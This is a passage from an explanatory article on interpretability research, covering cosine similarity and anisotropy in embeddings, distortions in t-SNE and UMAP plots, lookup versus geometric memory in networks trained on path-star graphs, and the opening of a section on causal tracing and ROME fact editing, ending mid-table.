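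A few oversized dimensions can distort the cosine more. In the film example, multiplying the first coordinate by about 22 would raise the cosine from 0 to 0.996. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the same value for the average cosine between two random sentences in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One of GPT-2's 768 coordinates accounts for 41% of the variance, and nearly every sentence vector points the same way. This crowding is called anisotropy.

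Parupudi tested 19 models that turn text into vectors, using 19 measures of similarity and seven datasets with known answers, such as whether two questions mean the same thing. Ten of the models spread their variance over many directions, and on these no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. On the other nine, which concentrate their variance in fewer directions, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the known answers by 0.055 on average. One of the best measures compares only the rank order of the coordinates, so a very large coordinate counts only as the highest.

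To test whether the crowded directions caused the problem, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from every vector. On the crowded models, cosine's correlation with the answers rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative's advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. On the well-spread models, the top directions carried useful information and removing them made cosine slightly worse, so deleting the largest directions automatically is a bad rule.

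Two of the models complicate the advice to train on cosines. E5-Mistral was trained this way but its vectors are crowded together, while multilingual BERT wasn't and its vectors are well spread. In both, how well cosine performed depended on the shape of the space rather than the training. Fixing the scale of the vectors, as Bouhsine recommends, therefore doesn't guarantee that their cosines separate one meaning from another. Parupudi's datasets contain short, mostly English texts. The results also concern how well a researcher can score similarity, so they don't show which directions the models use.

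Even a sound cosine is a sum of contributions from every axis of the vector space. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) rotated GloVe's word vectors to make individual axes easier to interpret. The rotation leaves all cosines unchanged but makes it possible to see what contributes to them. "Ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485, of which 0.296 comes from an axis whose leading words concern the spectrum and 0.014 from an axis about boxing. Two pairs of words with the same cosine can therefore be alike in quite different respects.

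### What a flat plot keeps

Researchers cannot plot 2,304 dimensions directly, so they reduce them to two. The simplest method, principal component analysis (PCA), projects the points onto the plane along which they vary most. This projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two groups that are far apart in the plot are at least as far apart in the original space. Points that coincide in the plot may still be far apart in a dimension it leaves out.

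The t-SNE method, which van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008, gives up distances in order to keep neighbours together. For each point i, it turns the distances $d_{ij}$ to the other points into probabilities of being a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The user chooses a number called the perplexity, which is roughly how many close neighbours each point should have. The program then sets the width $\sigma_i$ for each point separately to match the chosen perplexity. It then moves the points in the plane until a second set of probabilities, computed from the distances in the plot, matches the first as closely as possible.

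t-SNE gives every point its own width, so it counts more distant points as neighbours in sparse regions, and the plot evens out dense and sparse regions. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested this on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the plot showed them at about the same size. Another test used three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster and a perplexity of 50, the plot showed this difference in distance well, but with 200 points per cluster none of the settings they tried did.

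Gaps between clusters are no more reliable as a measure of separation. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, start from a property of the formula. If one adds the same number C to every squared distance, the numerator and each term of the denominator shrink by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, and all the probabilities stay as they were. Take clusters in which points are 1 apart, with a distance of 3 between points in different clusters. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes these figures to 31.64 and 31.76. The clusters have practically vanished, because all the points are now equally far apart to within 0.4%, yet t-SNE draws the same picture. (A set of n points may need n − 1 dimensions to have such distances, so the trick requires a large space.)

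Bergam and colleagues proved that every clustered dataset has doubles of this sort with arbitrarily weak clusters, and built one for real measurements of 2,638 cells. They also proved that nearly equidistant points can produce any plot that t-SNE can produce. In a demonstration with 200 points, changing the squared distances by about 1% produced completely different pictures. Vectors from a network can also be close to equidistant. If unrelated vectors of length 1 in 2,304 dimensions scatter evenly, the squared distances between them are 2, give or take about 2%.

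A double keeps the order of the distances, however, so each point still has the same nearest neighbours. The plot correctly shows which points are nearest, but not how much nearer they are. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that t-SNE shows clusters when the data contain well-separated ones. Their own results establish that one can't infer the strength of the clusters from the plot, but don't show how often real plots mislead.

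### Clusters in random data

Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions, so the points had no groups. At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE still arranged them in dramatic clumps, which a researcher might have mistaken for real structure. At a perplexity of 30, it spread them almost evenly, which fits a cloud whose points all lie at similar distances from one another. A perplexity of 2 is below the usual range of 5 to 50, but someone who tries many settings and keeps the most striking picture may well end up using it.

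UMAP, a newer method that many researchers now prefer, also focuses on each point's nearest neighbours and lets the user set how many to consider. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, warns that it can find structure in noise, much as people see constellations among the stars, and that the risk is greatest with small samples.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) describes a search for clusters in the activations of one layer of DeepRx, a neural network that decodes radio signals. When the researchers first reduced the activations to fewer dimensions with UMAP, the clustering program returned 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, it returned 139 clusters that were easier to interpret, including ones for weak and strong signals. The researchers suspect that UMAP split continuous regions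 into separate pieces. However, the program assigned only 19,000 activations to clusters without UMAP, compared with 24,000 with it.

Biologists have argued about these plots for longer, because they use them to sort cells by gene activity. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after flattening. Their measure of mismatch averaged more than 0.7, which means that typically fewer than 14 of the original neighbours remained among the nearest 30. They also placed evenly scattered random points in a UMAP plot fitted to real cells, and the points took on a shape like that of the cells. Finally, they trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. By their measures, this arrangement preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

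Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that these measures were the wrong ones. They agree that the plots don't preserve distances, but argue that better measures of neighbourhoods and cell types show that t-SNE and UMAP carry real biological information. Jeon, Park and colleagues, in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, similarly argue that the two methods separate existing clusters well, and that people misuse them when they read density or distance from the plots. Researchers may still use the plots to find candidate clusters, which they then have to confirm in the full space.

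Better software can't remove the problem entirely. A plane has room for only a few points that are all near one point but not near each other, so a plot may have to place points close together that aren't neighbours in the data. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no fixed number of dimensions is enough to keep all neighbours close and all other points far apart. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a program that at least lets users inspect where a plot is distorted.

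Flat plots distort the distances between features, so the separate areas that Templeton and colleagues described within neighbourhoods of features may not be real. The distortion does not affect their finding about which features were nearest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because they calculated nearness from cosines.

### Clusters that do nothing

Clusters can exist in the full activation space and still have no effect on a network's output. Suppose a network classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and its last activation has two coordinates. The first is 10 for English reviews and −10 for French ones. The second is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, and the output depends only on the second. A plot of both coordinates shows two clusters, English and French, because language accounts for 99% of the variance. Two English reviews with opposite verdicts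 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while an English and a French review with the same verdict have a cosine similarity of −0.98.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features of their inputs and tried to give each feature the same role in the task. Features that were simpler to compute or learned earlier accounted for more of the variation in the activations, even when the network had learned all of them equally well. Clusters and cosine similarities mostly reflect whatever varies most, so they can make a network appear to rely on simple features when a complex one matters just as much.

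A dimension with large values may distort comparisons between sentences and still be essential to the model's computation. Parupudi cites work by Kovaleva and colleagues, who found that removing a few outlier dimensions from BERT harms the model.

Networks that behave the same way can also differ in their internal arrangement. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from an open-ended process in which people repeatedly picked the pictures they liked and the program varied the underlying networks. Others learned to reproduce the same pictures by ordinary gradient descent. In the networks from the open-ended process, changing one weight could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as the opening of the skull's mouth. Gradient descent produced networks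 in which the information about such parts was scattered and mixed up, which the researchers call a fractured entangled representation.

Each of these networks draws only one picture, so it is still a hypothesis that large language models are fractured in the same way. But the comparison shows that two networks with the same outputs can be very different inside, so a network that answers questions about capitals well may have arranged countries and capitals untidily.

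A causal intervention can show whether a network uses a structure or merely contains it. In the film-review network, setting the first coordinate to zero merges the two clusters completely but changes no verdicts. Reversing the second coordinate flips every verdict, although the plot hardly changes. Bhalla and colleagues ran this kind of test on the days of the week, and the model's answers changed. Parupudi's removal of the crowded directions altered the similarity scores, but it was not a test of this kind because nobody checked the models' predictions afterwards.

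An intervention that makes a large change to an activation may push it into a state that no real text produces, and the output may change for that reason alone. Researchers can limit this problem by replacing the activation with one from another real input, and by comparing the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. An intervention may also have no effect because the network uses a copy of the same information held elsewhere.

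### Checking a claim of nearness

Suppose the activations for "France" and "Paris" have a cosine of 0.6 at layer 12. This figure means little without a baseline from the same layer. A good baseline uses pairs of equally frequent words without this connection, such as "France" with "Tokyo" and "Japan" with "Paris". Random vectors are unsuitable because real activations may share a large common component. If the mismatched pairs have cosines of 0.59, "France" and "Paris" are barely closer than words without the connection. In GPT-2, where activations are crowded together, a cosine of 0.6 would mean that the two words were unusually far apart.

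A second measure can show whether a result depends on a few large coordinates, but only if it differs enough from the first. In Parupudi's tests, cosine, angle and the ordinary correlation between coordinates ranked pairs almost identically, so agreement among them adds little evidence. A measure based on the rank order of the coordinates is more informative, as is cosine recomputed without the directions of greatest variance. If "Paris" is among the nearest neighbours of "France" by one measure but not the other, researchers who describe the words as close should say which measure they used.

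If the evidence is a plot, the researcher should look for the same neighbours and clusters in the original dimensions. It also helps to run the plotting program at the same settings on random data with the same number of points and dimensions, because any clusters that appear there come from the method.

An intervention is needed only to test the claim that nearness helps the model answer. One could move the activation for "France" away from the activation for "Paris" in one run, and move it the same distance at a right angle to that direction in another. If the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" falls by the same amount in both runs, the model's answer doesn't depend specifically on the two activations being close. The cosine similarity would still describe the activations correctly, but the model would have to link the country to its capital through something other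 than the distance between them.

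## Do networks memorise by lookup or by arrangement?

If the distance between two embeddings doesn't account for a learned link, a weight matrix may hold the link instead. In a summary for general readers, Noroozizadeh and colleagues illustrate the two possibilities with countries that share a border. A network could store a table of neighbouring pairs or develop something like an atlas. Both give the right answer to "Which country borders Portugal?" The atlas also shows that Portugal is closer to France than to Poland, which no single entry in the table records.

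### Two definitions

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Noroozizadeh and colleagues treat the facts to be memorised as a graph. Items are nodes, and an edge joins two items that appear together in training. They write f(u)[v] for the network's score for v as the next token after u.

In an associative memory, this score is high only if an edge joins u and v. The simplest version is

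$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v),$$

where the embeddings Φ are random or perpendicular and W is a sum of outer products, one per edge. In a geometric memory, the score for every pair reflects how closely the graph connects the two items, including through other items. The simplest version has no matrix in the middle:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v).$$

Suppose a network is trained on two separate chains, A–B–C and X–Y–Z, by pairing A with B, B with C, X with Y, and Y with Z. The adjacency matrix of this graph has a 1 for each of these pairs and a 0 everywhere else, and an ideal lookup reproduces it exactly. C and X are therefore equally unrelated to A in the lookup, because both have a 0 with A.

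The matrix's leading eigenvectors, its dominant patterns, can be used to arrange the items. There are two, each with an eigenvalue, or strength, of √2. One has the values 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5 on A, B and C and zero on the other chain. The other has the same values on X, Y and Z and zero on A, B and C. Keeping only these two and multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue gives every item two coordinates. A and C are at (0.59, 0), B at (0.84, 0), X and Z at (0, 0.59), and Y at (0, 0.84).

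| Pair | Steps apart | Score by lookup | Score by arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| A and X | no connection | 0 | 0 |
| B and B | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

A and C never appeared together, yet they have a score of 0.35 because both are linked to B. But the scores are less precise, as the score for A and B falls by half and B's best match is now B itself.

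The patterns that this arrangement leaves out contain the information needed for precision. One of them, 0.5, −0.71, 0.5, has an eigenvalue of −√2. Adding it back raises the score for A and B by 0.50 and lowers the score for A and C by 0.35, which restores the lookup scores. The two kinds of memory can therefore contain the same edges and differ in how much weight they give to the leading patterns.

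Noroozizadeh and colleagues also use a wider definition of geometric memory. It includes networks whose scores match the lookup but whose embeddings contain the leading patterns, which a probe (a simple model trained on the embeddings) can extract. It also allows the arrangement to be in a later layer. The wider definition makes the claim harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no arrangement may have looked in the wrong layer or used the wrong probe.

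### Finding the start of a path from its end

To find out which kind of memory a network has, Noroozizadeh and colleagues needed a task that is easy with one kind and very hard with the other. They used path-star graphs, in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from a central node, the root. The largest graphs in their main result had 50,000 nodes, each named with an arbitrary number.

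The training data mixed two kinds of examples. Edge examples had a node as input and a neighbour as the target, and they covered every edge in both directions. Path examples had the last node of a path, the leaf, as input and the whole path from the root outwards as the target. Only 75% of the paths appeared in path examples. The test was to produce the remaining paths from their leaves, when the network had trained on all their edges but never on the whole paths.

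Suppose one path runs from the root through 17, 52, 8 and 31 to the leaf 64. Given 64, the network has to output 17 first. The later nodes are easy, because 17 and 52 each have only one onward neighbour. But the root may have 10,000 neighbours, and only the leaf identifies the right one. With a lookup, the network would have to retrieve 31 from 64, then 8, then 52, then 17, without outputting any of the intermediate results.

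It is hard to see how training could produce this chain of lookups, because it scores only the answer. A network that gets three of the four lookups right does no better than one that gets none right, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the search time to grow exponentially with the length of the path, though they have no proof for this particular task. They cite work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, who designed path-star graphs as a test in which the prompt lists the graph's edges. In that version, transformers failed even on tiny graphs and chose a path at random.

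The networks succeeded when the graph was in their weights instead of the prompt. A 12-layer transformer and Mamba, a network without attention, achieved up to 100% accuracy on paths they had never seen whole. The result held when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained only on the first step, so it did not depend on training on the later nodes of each path. Networks tracing the path back from the leaf would be expected to learn the nodes in reverse order, but these networks did not.

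The embeddings suggest how the networks did it. A leaf's embedding was closer to that of the first node on its own path than to those of other paths' first nodes, even for paths held back for the test. A network with this arrangement can choose the neighbour of the root whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the leaf's, in one step however long the path is. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the same transformer failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data. This supports the explanation, although failure over one range of settings doesn't prove that a network using lookup could never learn the task.

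On the large graphs, the transformer succeeded only when trained on edges in both directions. It failed when trained on the outward edges alone, as one would expect from the reversal curse. On a harder graph, in which the paths kept branching, accuracy was above chance, but the task was much harder when the test branches shared no nodes with the training paths. *Geometric Memory*, an informal and unfinished reproduction, reports about 60% accuracy on a graph of 1,111 nodes. A larger run was cancelled early, when accuracy on unseen paths was still zero. The cancelled run is too little evidence to count against the original result, but the reproduction does not confirm that result at full scale either.

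### Explanations that don't work

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four explanations of how training might force a network to learn an arrangement and rejected them all, which makes it more surprising that networks learn one.

Networks trained only on edges still learned similar embeddings for the leaf and first node of the same path, especially in Mamba. The similarity therefore did not depend on path examples, which would be the most obvious cause because they reward a network for linking nodes that belong together. After edge-only training, a transformer could learn to find the first step on unseen paths, although its accuracy peaked briefly and fell as training continued.

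The transformer could store all the graph's edges as a lookup if it spread them across its matrices. The researchers say that a single matrix about 400 wide can store more associations than the graph has edges, but this overestimates its capacity. By the exact formula of Barnfield and colleagues, a matrix of width 384 holds only about 8,000 random associations. However, the transformer has twelve layers with several matrices each.

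The researchers' experiments on tiny graphs are more convincing. They built a small network with a single layer between the input and output embeddings. When they froze the embeddings, the network could store edges only by lookup, and it stored every one. When they let the embeddings change and altered nothing else, an arrangement formed. In wide networks, an arrangement also formed without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorising case by case.

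A third possible explanation is that gradient descent finds the arrangement more easily than the lookup. The results refute this for wide networks, where a lookup is easiest to find, but not for every network. Gradient descent found the lookup in 2 steps and the arrangement in about 100, but the gap depends on the settings. The lookup formed in 2 steps in a network with 512-dimensional embeddings and a learning rate of 0.1 (the learning rate sets the size of each weight change). At that rate the arrangement did not form at all, and at the lower rates of 0.01 and 0.001 it took about 200 steps. With 32 dimensions, storing the tiny path-star graph by lookup took roughly 500 steps.

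Finally, an arrangement often describes language more compactly than a list does, because thousands of co-occurrences follow from a few properties of each word. But the edges of a path-star graph don't follow from one another, and there are almost exactly as many edges as nodes. For 10,000 paths of five nodes each, listing every edge takes about 0.8 million bits in one direction, or 1.6 million in both. By the researchers' rough formula, storing a position for every node takes about 1.7 million. This argument doesn't apply to graphs with many edges per node, where positions could take far fewer bits than a list.

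Noroozizadeh and colleagues use the term "memorisation puzzle" for the remaining question of why training produces an arrangement when a lookup also fits the data, is easier to find and takes no more space. They accept that a subtler pressure might explain it. One candidate is a bias towards solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

Their own experiments also show that whether a network memorises by lookup or by arrangement depends partly on the training setup. On a ring of nodes, with a learning rate of 0.0001, embeddings with starting values of about 0.02 developed a weak arrangement, while those with starting values of about 1 stayed nearly perpendicular and the network became a pure lookup. A higher learning rate, weight decay or dropout moved it back towards an arrangement. This suggests that large starting values and small steps leave the embeddings close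 to where they began, so the layer between them has to store the links.

### Why smooth patterns survive

The researchers can say more about what shape the arrangement takes. They studied the simplest network that can form one, in which the score for two nodes is just the dot product of their embeddings. No matrix stands between the embeddings, so an ordinary lookup is impossible. Training on edges changes the table of embeddings V by

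$$\Delta V = \eta\, C V, \qquad C = (D^{-1}A - P) + (D^{-1}A - P)^\top.$$

Here η is the learning rate. $D^{-1}A$ contains the correct probabilities, with every neighbour of a node equally likely, and P contains the network's current ones. C therefore measures the network's error.

Suppose the graph is a ring of 15 nodes and the embeddings start out long and nearly perpendicular. Each node then has its highest score with itself, so P is close to the identity matrix, and C shrinks every pattern around the ring except the constant one. A pattern that rises and falls once around the ring shrinks by 0.17η per step, while one that almost alternates from node to node shrinks by 3.96η, about 23 times as fast. As the jagged patterns disappear, neighbouring embeddings become more alike and the network's probabilities improve. The error along the smoothest patterns reaches zero while those patterns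 are still present, and training stops changing them. One cosine and one sine remain, and they place the nodes on a circle, as with the months of the year in word vectors.

The surviving patterns also explain how an arrangement links items that were never paired in training. Multiplying the adjacency matrix by itself counts the two-step routes between items, and higher powers count longer routes. Each multiplication scales every pattern by its eigenvalue again, so patterns with large eigenvalues dominate the counts of long routes. A network that keeps mainly these patterns therefore keeps the information about distant connections.

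Earlier theories relied on a constraint, such as too few dimensions or stopping training early, to produce smooth patterns. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed these patterns without any such constraint, using 100 dimensions for a graph of only 15 nodes. Their explanation combines measurements on small graphs with a partial, informal proof. One difficulty for this explanation is that on some graphs the constant pattern can slowly come to dominate and make all the nodes alike unless training stops in time.

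The more serious gap is that this simple network cannot memorise by lookup. The account describes the arrangement that forms without that option, but doesn't explain why deeper networks don't rely on lookup alone. The researchers conjecture that transformers combine lookup and arrangement, because the arrangements in transformers look like untidy versions of those in the simple network.

Some of the untidiness comes from a correction to nodes' scores with themselves. In the two chains, B scored highest with itself, which is an error if B never follows B in the training data. The pattern 0.5, −0.71, 0.5 corrects the error and puts A and C on one side and B on the other. Networks that can represent such patterns often do, and plots of their embeddings then zigzag. Direct neighbours end up far apart, sometimes with negative cosines, while nodes two steps apart are close together, so searching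 for memorised links by high cosine would find the wrong pairs. The zigzags usually disappeared when the training data also included an edge from each node to itself.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues list further limits. They tested symbolic tasks on a few types of graph, with small and medium-sized transformers trained from scratch. They do not know how to separate the two kinds of memory in a network with many layers. They also say that lookup is enough to explain how transformers recall unrelated facts. Many of the questions people ask language models require this kind of recall.

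### Answers inside the subject's embedding

Ravfogel and colleagues studied facts of the form "subject, relation, answer", such as France, capital, Paris. In their account, a subject's embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each answer, and the feed-forward layer selects the one that matches the relation in the question.

A small case shows how the selection works. Let the code for Paris be (1, −1) and the code for the euro (1, 1). France's embedding places its capital in the first block and its currency in the second, giving (1, −1, 1, 1). Now the question asks for relation number 2, the currency. For each block, the layer calculates a penalty p, which is twice the difference between the block's number and the relation's number. It then replaces every entry v in the block with

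$$\max(0,\, v - p) - \max(0,\, -v - p).$$

In the currency block, p is 0, and the formula returns v unchanged. In the capital block, p is 2, and both terms are zero because v is only ever 1 or −1. Adding the blocks gives (1, 1), the euro. The layer needs no information about France, the euro or any other fact to do this.

With N subjects and R relations, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

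dimensions are enough. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations that is 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. The width of the feed-forward layer also grows only with the logarithm of N.

This construction doesn't store more facts in the same space. The embedding table has a row of d numbers for every subject, so the table grows at least in proportion to the number of subjects. The researchers say the total number of parameters is similar to that of a lookup. Random facts can't be compressed, so the construction only moves them from the layers to the table. This can still save computation, because the network uses only the rows for the tokens in its input, whereas every input passes through the layers.

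Training produced much the same solution. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts, with input embeddings either trained or frozen at random values. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the networks with trained embeddings memorised every fact at 128 dimensions, while those with frozen embeddings needed 512. In another test, with eight relations and a narrow feed-forward layer of fixed width, the required dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained, but almost in proportion to the number of subjects when they were frozen.

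The researchers then fitted one linear map per relation from a subject's embedding to its answer, and tested the maps on other subjects. The maps were almost always right for trained embeddings and no better than chance for frozen ones. Because the facts were random, nothing else about those subjects could have revealed the answers, so the trained embeddings must have contained them.

The strongest evidence comes from giving a trained network new facts. The researchers froze everything except the subject embeddings and drew a new random answer for every question. They used the linear maps to calculate embeddings that would encode the new answers and put these into the table. The network gave many of the new answers correctly without further training, although its frozen feed-forward layer had never processed the new facts. If that layer had stored the old facts, accuracy should have fallen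 to chance. When the researchers repeated the test on the networks with frozen embeddings, accuracy was close to chance.

The two kinds of memory also produce different mistakes. With too few dimensions, the answers packed into one embedding should interfere with one another, and the network should confuse facts about the same subject. The researchers tested this by comparing networks of similar accuracy.

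| Input embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that are another fact about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

A random wrong answer would fall into this group only 0.37% of the time. The pattern could help identify the kind of memory in other networks, but it would be harder to see in language models. In this experiment, all relations drew their answers from one pool, whereas a language model that has learned that capitals are cities can rule out "euro" as the capital of France without having learned anything about France.

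Ravfogel and colleagues call this memory geometric, but its structure differs from the one Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe with the same word. In the selector construction, France's embedding contains the code for Paris but nothing about what Paris is linked to, so the scores are as local as those of a lookup table, even though the facts are stored in the embeddings.

The difference matters for questions that combine facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" On a path-star graph, a whole path can share one direction, so a single step can replace many, but random facts have no shared structure like this. With 16 relations, there are 65,536 different four-step questions about each subject, and an embedding would have to hold all the answers in advance. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a network that answers without intermediate steps needs either embeddings that grow exponentially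 with the number of steps or large layers that store the facts. If the network outputs each intermediate answer, it can use that answer's embedding to take the next step. Their one-layer networks with 256 dimensions answered four-step questions almost perfectly with intermediate answers, and much worse without them.

### From random facts to language models

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models, including Llama 3.1 and a version of Qwen3 with 14 billion weights. They trained linear probes to predict an answer's row in the output table from the model's activation for the subject. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people, such as birthplace and occupation, and 0.44 for facts about films. A score of 1 would mean that the right token always ranked first, and 0.5 that it always ranked second. Another language model had compiled these facts,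 so the researchers repeated the test on T-REx, a set of facts that people had checked against Wikipedia. There the probes ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

These results show that the activations contain information about the answers, but not whether the network memorises by lookup or by arrangement. In the experiments with random facts, the answers were in the embedding table. In the pretrained models, the probes did considerably worse on the input embeddings than on the middle and later layers, with a score of 0.44 for people. A lookup would produce the same improvement across layers. If an early feed-forward layer retrieves "Paris" when it processes "France" and adds it to the activation, a probe on any later layer will detect it.

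Real facts are also easier to guess than random ones. A French-sounding name suggests a French birthplace, so a probe can succeed on new people even if the model has stored nothing about them individually. Comparing the probe with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer doesn't rule this out. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the evidence from pretrained models as correlational.

A small language model that they trained from scratch offers somewhat better evidence. It had a single layer and memorised about 184,000 sentences stating real facts. Probes ranked the correct answer first 71% of the time when applied to the embeddings, compared with 52% when applied to the layer's output. This shows that a model can store facts from sentences in its embeddings, at least when it has only one layer where it could store them instead.

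*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) provides evidence that lookup can work. Its transformers recalled facts from feed-forward layers built or trained to store them, and scored over 99% on a measure of whether the answers came from those layers rather than from attention. But this required modifying the transformer first, for instance by removing the connections that let activations bypass a layer. The experiments therefore show that a transformer can use such a layer, but not that ordinary training creates one. Many theorems about lookup, including those in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, assume random embeddings, which rules out an arrangement from the start.

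The synthetic experiments show that ordinary training can build an arrangement where a lookup would have been enough. They are much weaker evidence about how a large language model stores a fact such as the capital of France. Such a model has dozens of layers and learns facts from varied wording, and most names span several tokens, so often no single row of the embedding table could hold the answers. If language models arranged their facts well, one would expect them to answer questions like "What is the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace?" without intermediate steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that studies of such questions have had limited or mixed results.

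### Both at once, and how to tell

A network could use both lookup and arrangement. In the two chains, the embeddings could supply approximate scores of 0.50 for A and B and 0.35 for A and C, while a weight matrix added 0.50 to the first and subtracted 0.35 from the second. The network would then recall its facts exactly and still have information about pairs it had never seen. The balance could also shift during training. In earlier studies, transformers learned individual facts long before they could combine them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues interpret this as lookup forming early and arrangement following.

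Researchers could measure the balance between lookup and arrangement by moving part of one trained network into another. They would train two copies of a language model from the same starting weights on the same ordinary text, plus statements about several thousand invented people, each named by a single new token. The training data would differ only in the people's birthplaces, which would be shuffled for the second copy. The researchers would then move the embedding rows for the names from the first copy into the second and ask it where each person was born. If it gave the first copy's answers, the facts would be in the rows. If it still gave the second copy's answers, they would be in the layers. A mixture would show how the facts are divided between the two.

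Two copies can diverge in training until a row from one is meaningless in the other. To check for this, one could include a few hundred people with the same birthplace in both copies. Their transplanted rows should still give the right answer unless the copies have diverged. For ordinary names of several tokens, one could transplant activations after each layer instead, but this would be less decisive because an answer looked up in an early layer would also move with the activation.

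The exchange would not show whether the model had anything like an atlas, because the selector construction would pass the test with purely local facts. To test for an atlas, the added text could cover chains in which one person taught a second, who taught a third, but mention only direct pairs of teacher and pupil. Researchers could then compare the embeddings of the first and third person in a chain with those of people from different chains who appeared equally often. If the model uses a lookup, there should be no difference. If it uses an arrangement of the kind in the path-star experiments, the embeddings of people from the same chain should be measurably more alike, and with a little practice on other chains the model should be able to name a teacher's teacher in one step.

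## Does a fact have a location in the weights?

If an ordinary language model stores facts as entries, it should be possible to find and replace one without changing the others. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights.

### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing, a method for finding a fact, runs the same prompt three times. For example, the prompt might be "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the first run, researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model loses most of the information about which building the prompt concerns. In an example with a similar prompt from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cuts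 the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In the third run, researchers add the same noise but restore one activation from the first run, at one layer and one token. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that activation matters.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the output of feed-forward layers at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

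A restored activation contains everything that earlier layers have computed, so these figures don't show which layers did the necessary computation. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the third run with the feed-forward layers at that token frozen in their noisy state. Restoring an activation from the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one from higher layers worked almost as well as before. The necessary computation must happen in the middle feed-forward layers. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference.

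They inferred from this that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well.

### Rewriting one entry

To test the idea on the weights themselves, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a linear associative memory. Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first needs a key. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the layer's coefficients at the last token. It then searches for a value, an output vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a"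 much as they were, so that only the location changes. Finally, ROME writes the new key $k_*$ and value $v_*$ into the matrix:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

C is a matrix that describes how the layer's keys overlap, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

The factor $C^{-1}$ limits how much an edit changes the other entries. In the two-fact memory described earlier, the France key was (1, 0) and the tilted Japan key was (0.2, 0.98). Adding an outer product with the France key would move Japan's answer by 0.2 times the change to France's answer. But $C^{-1}k_*$ points along (0.98, −0.2), which is perpendicular to the Japan key, so ROME would leave Japan's answer unchanged. A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so every edit disturbs some of them, and the formula can only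 minimise the total disturbance.

Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer.

| | Before editing | Fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
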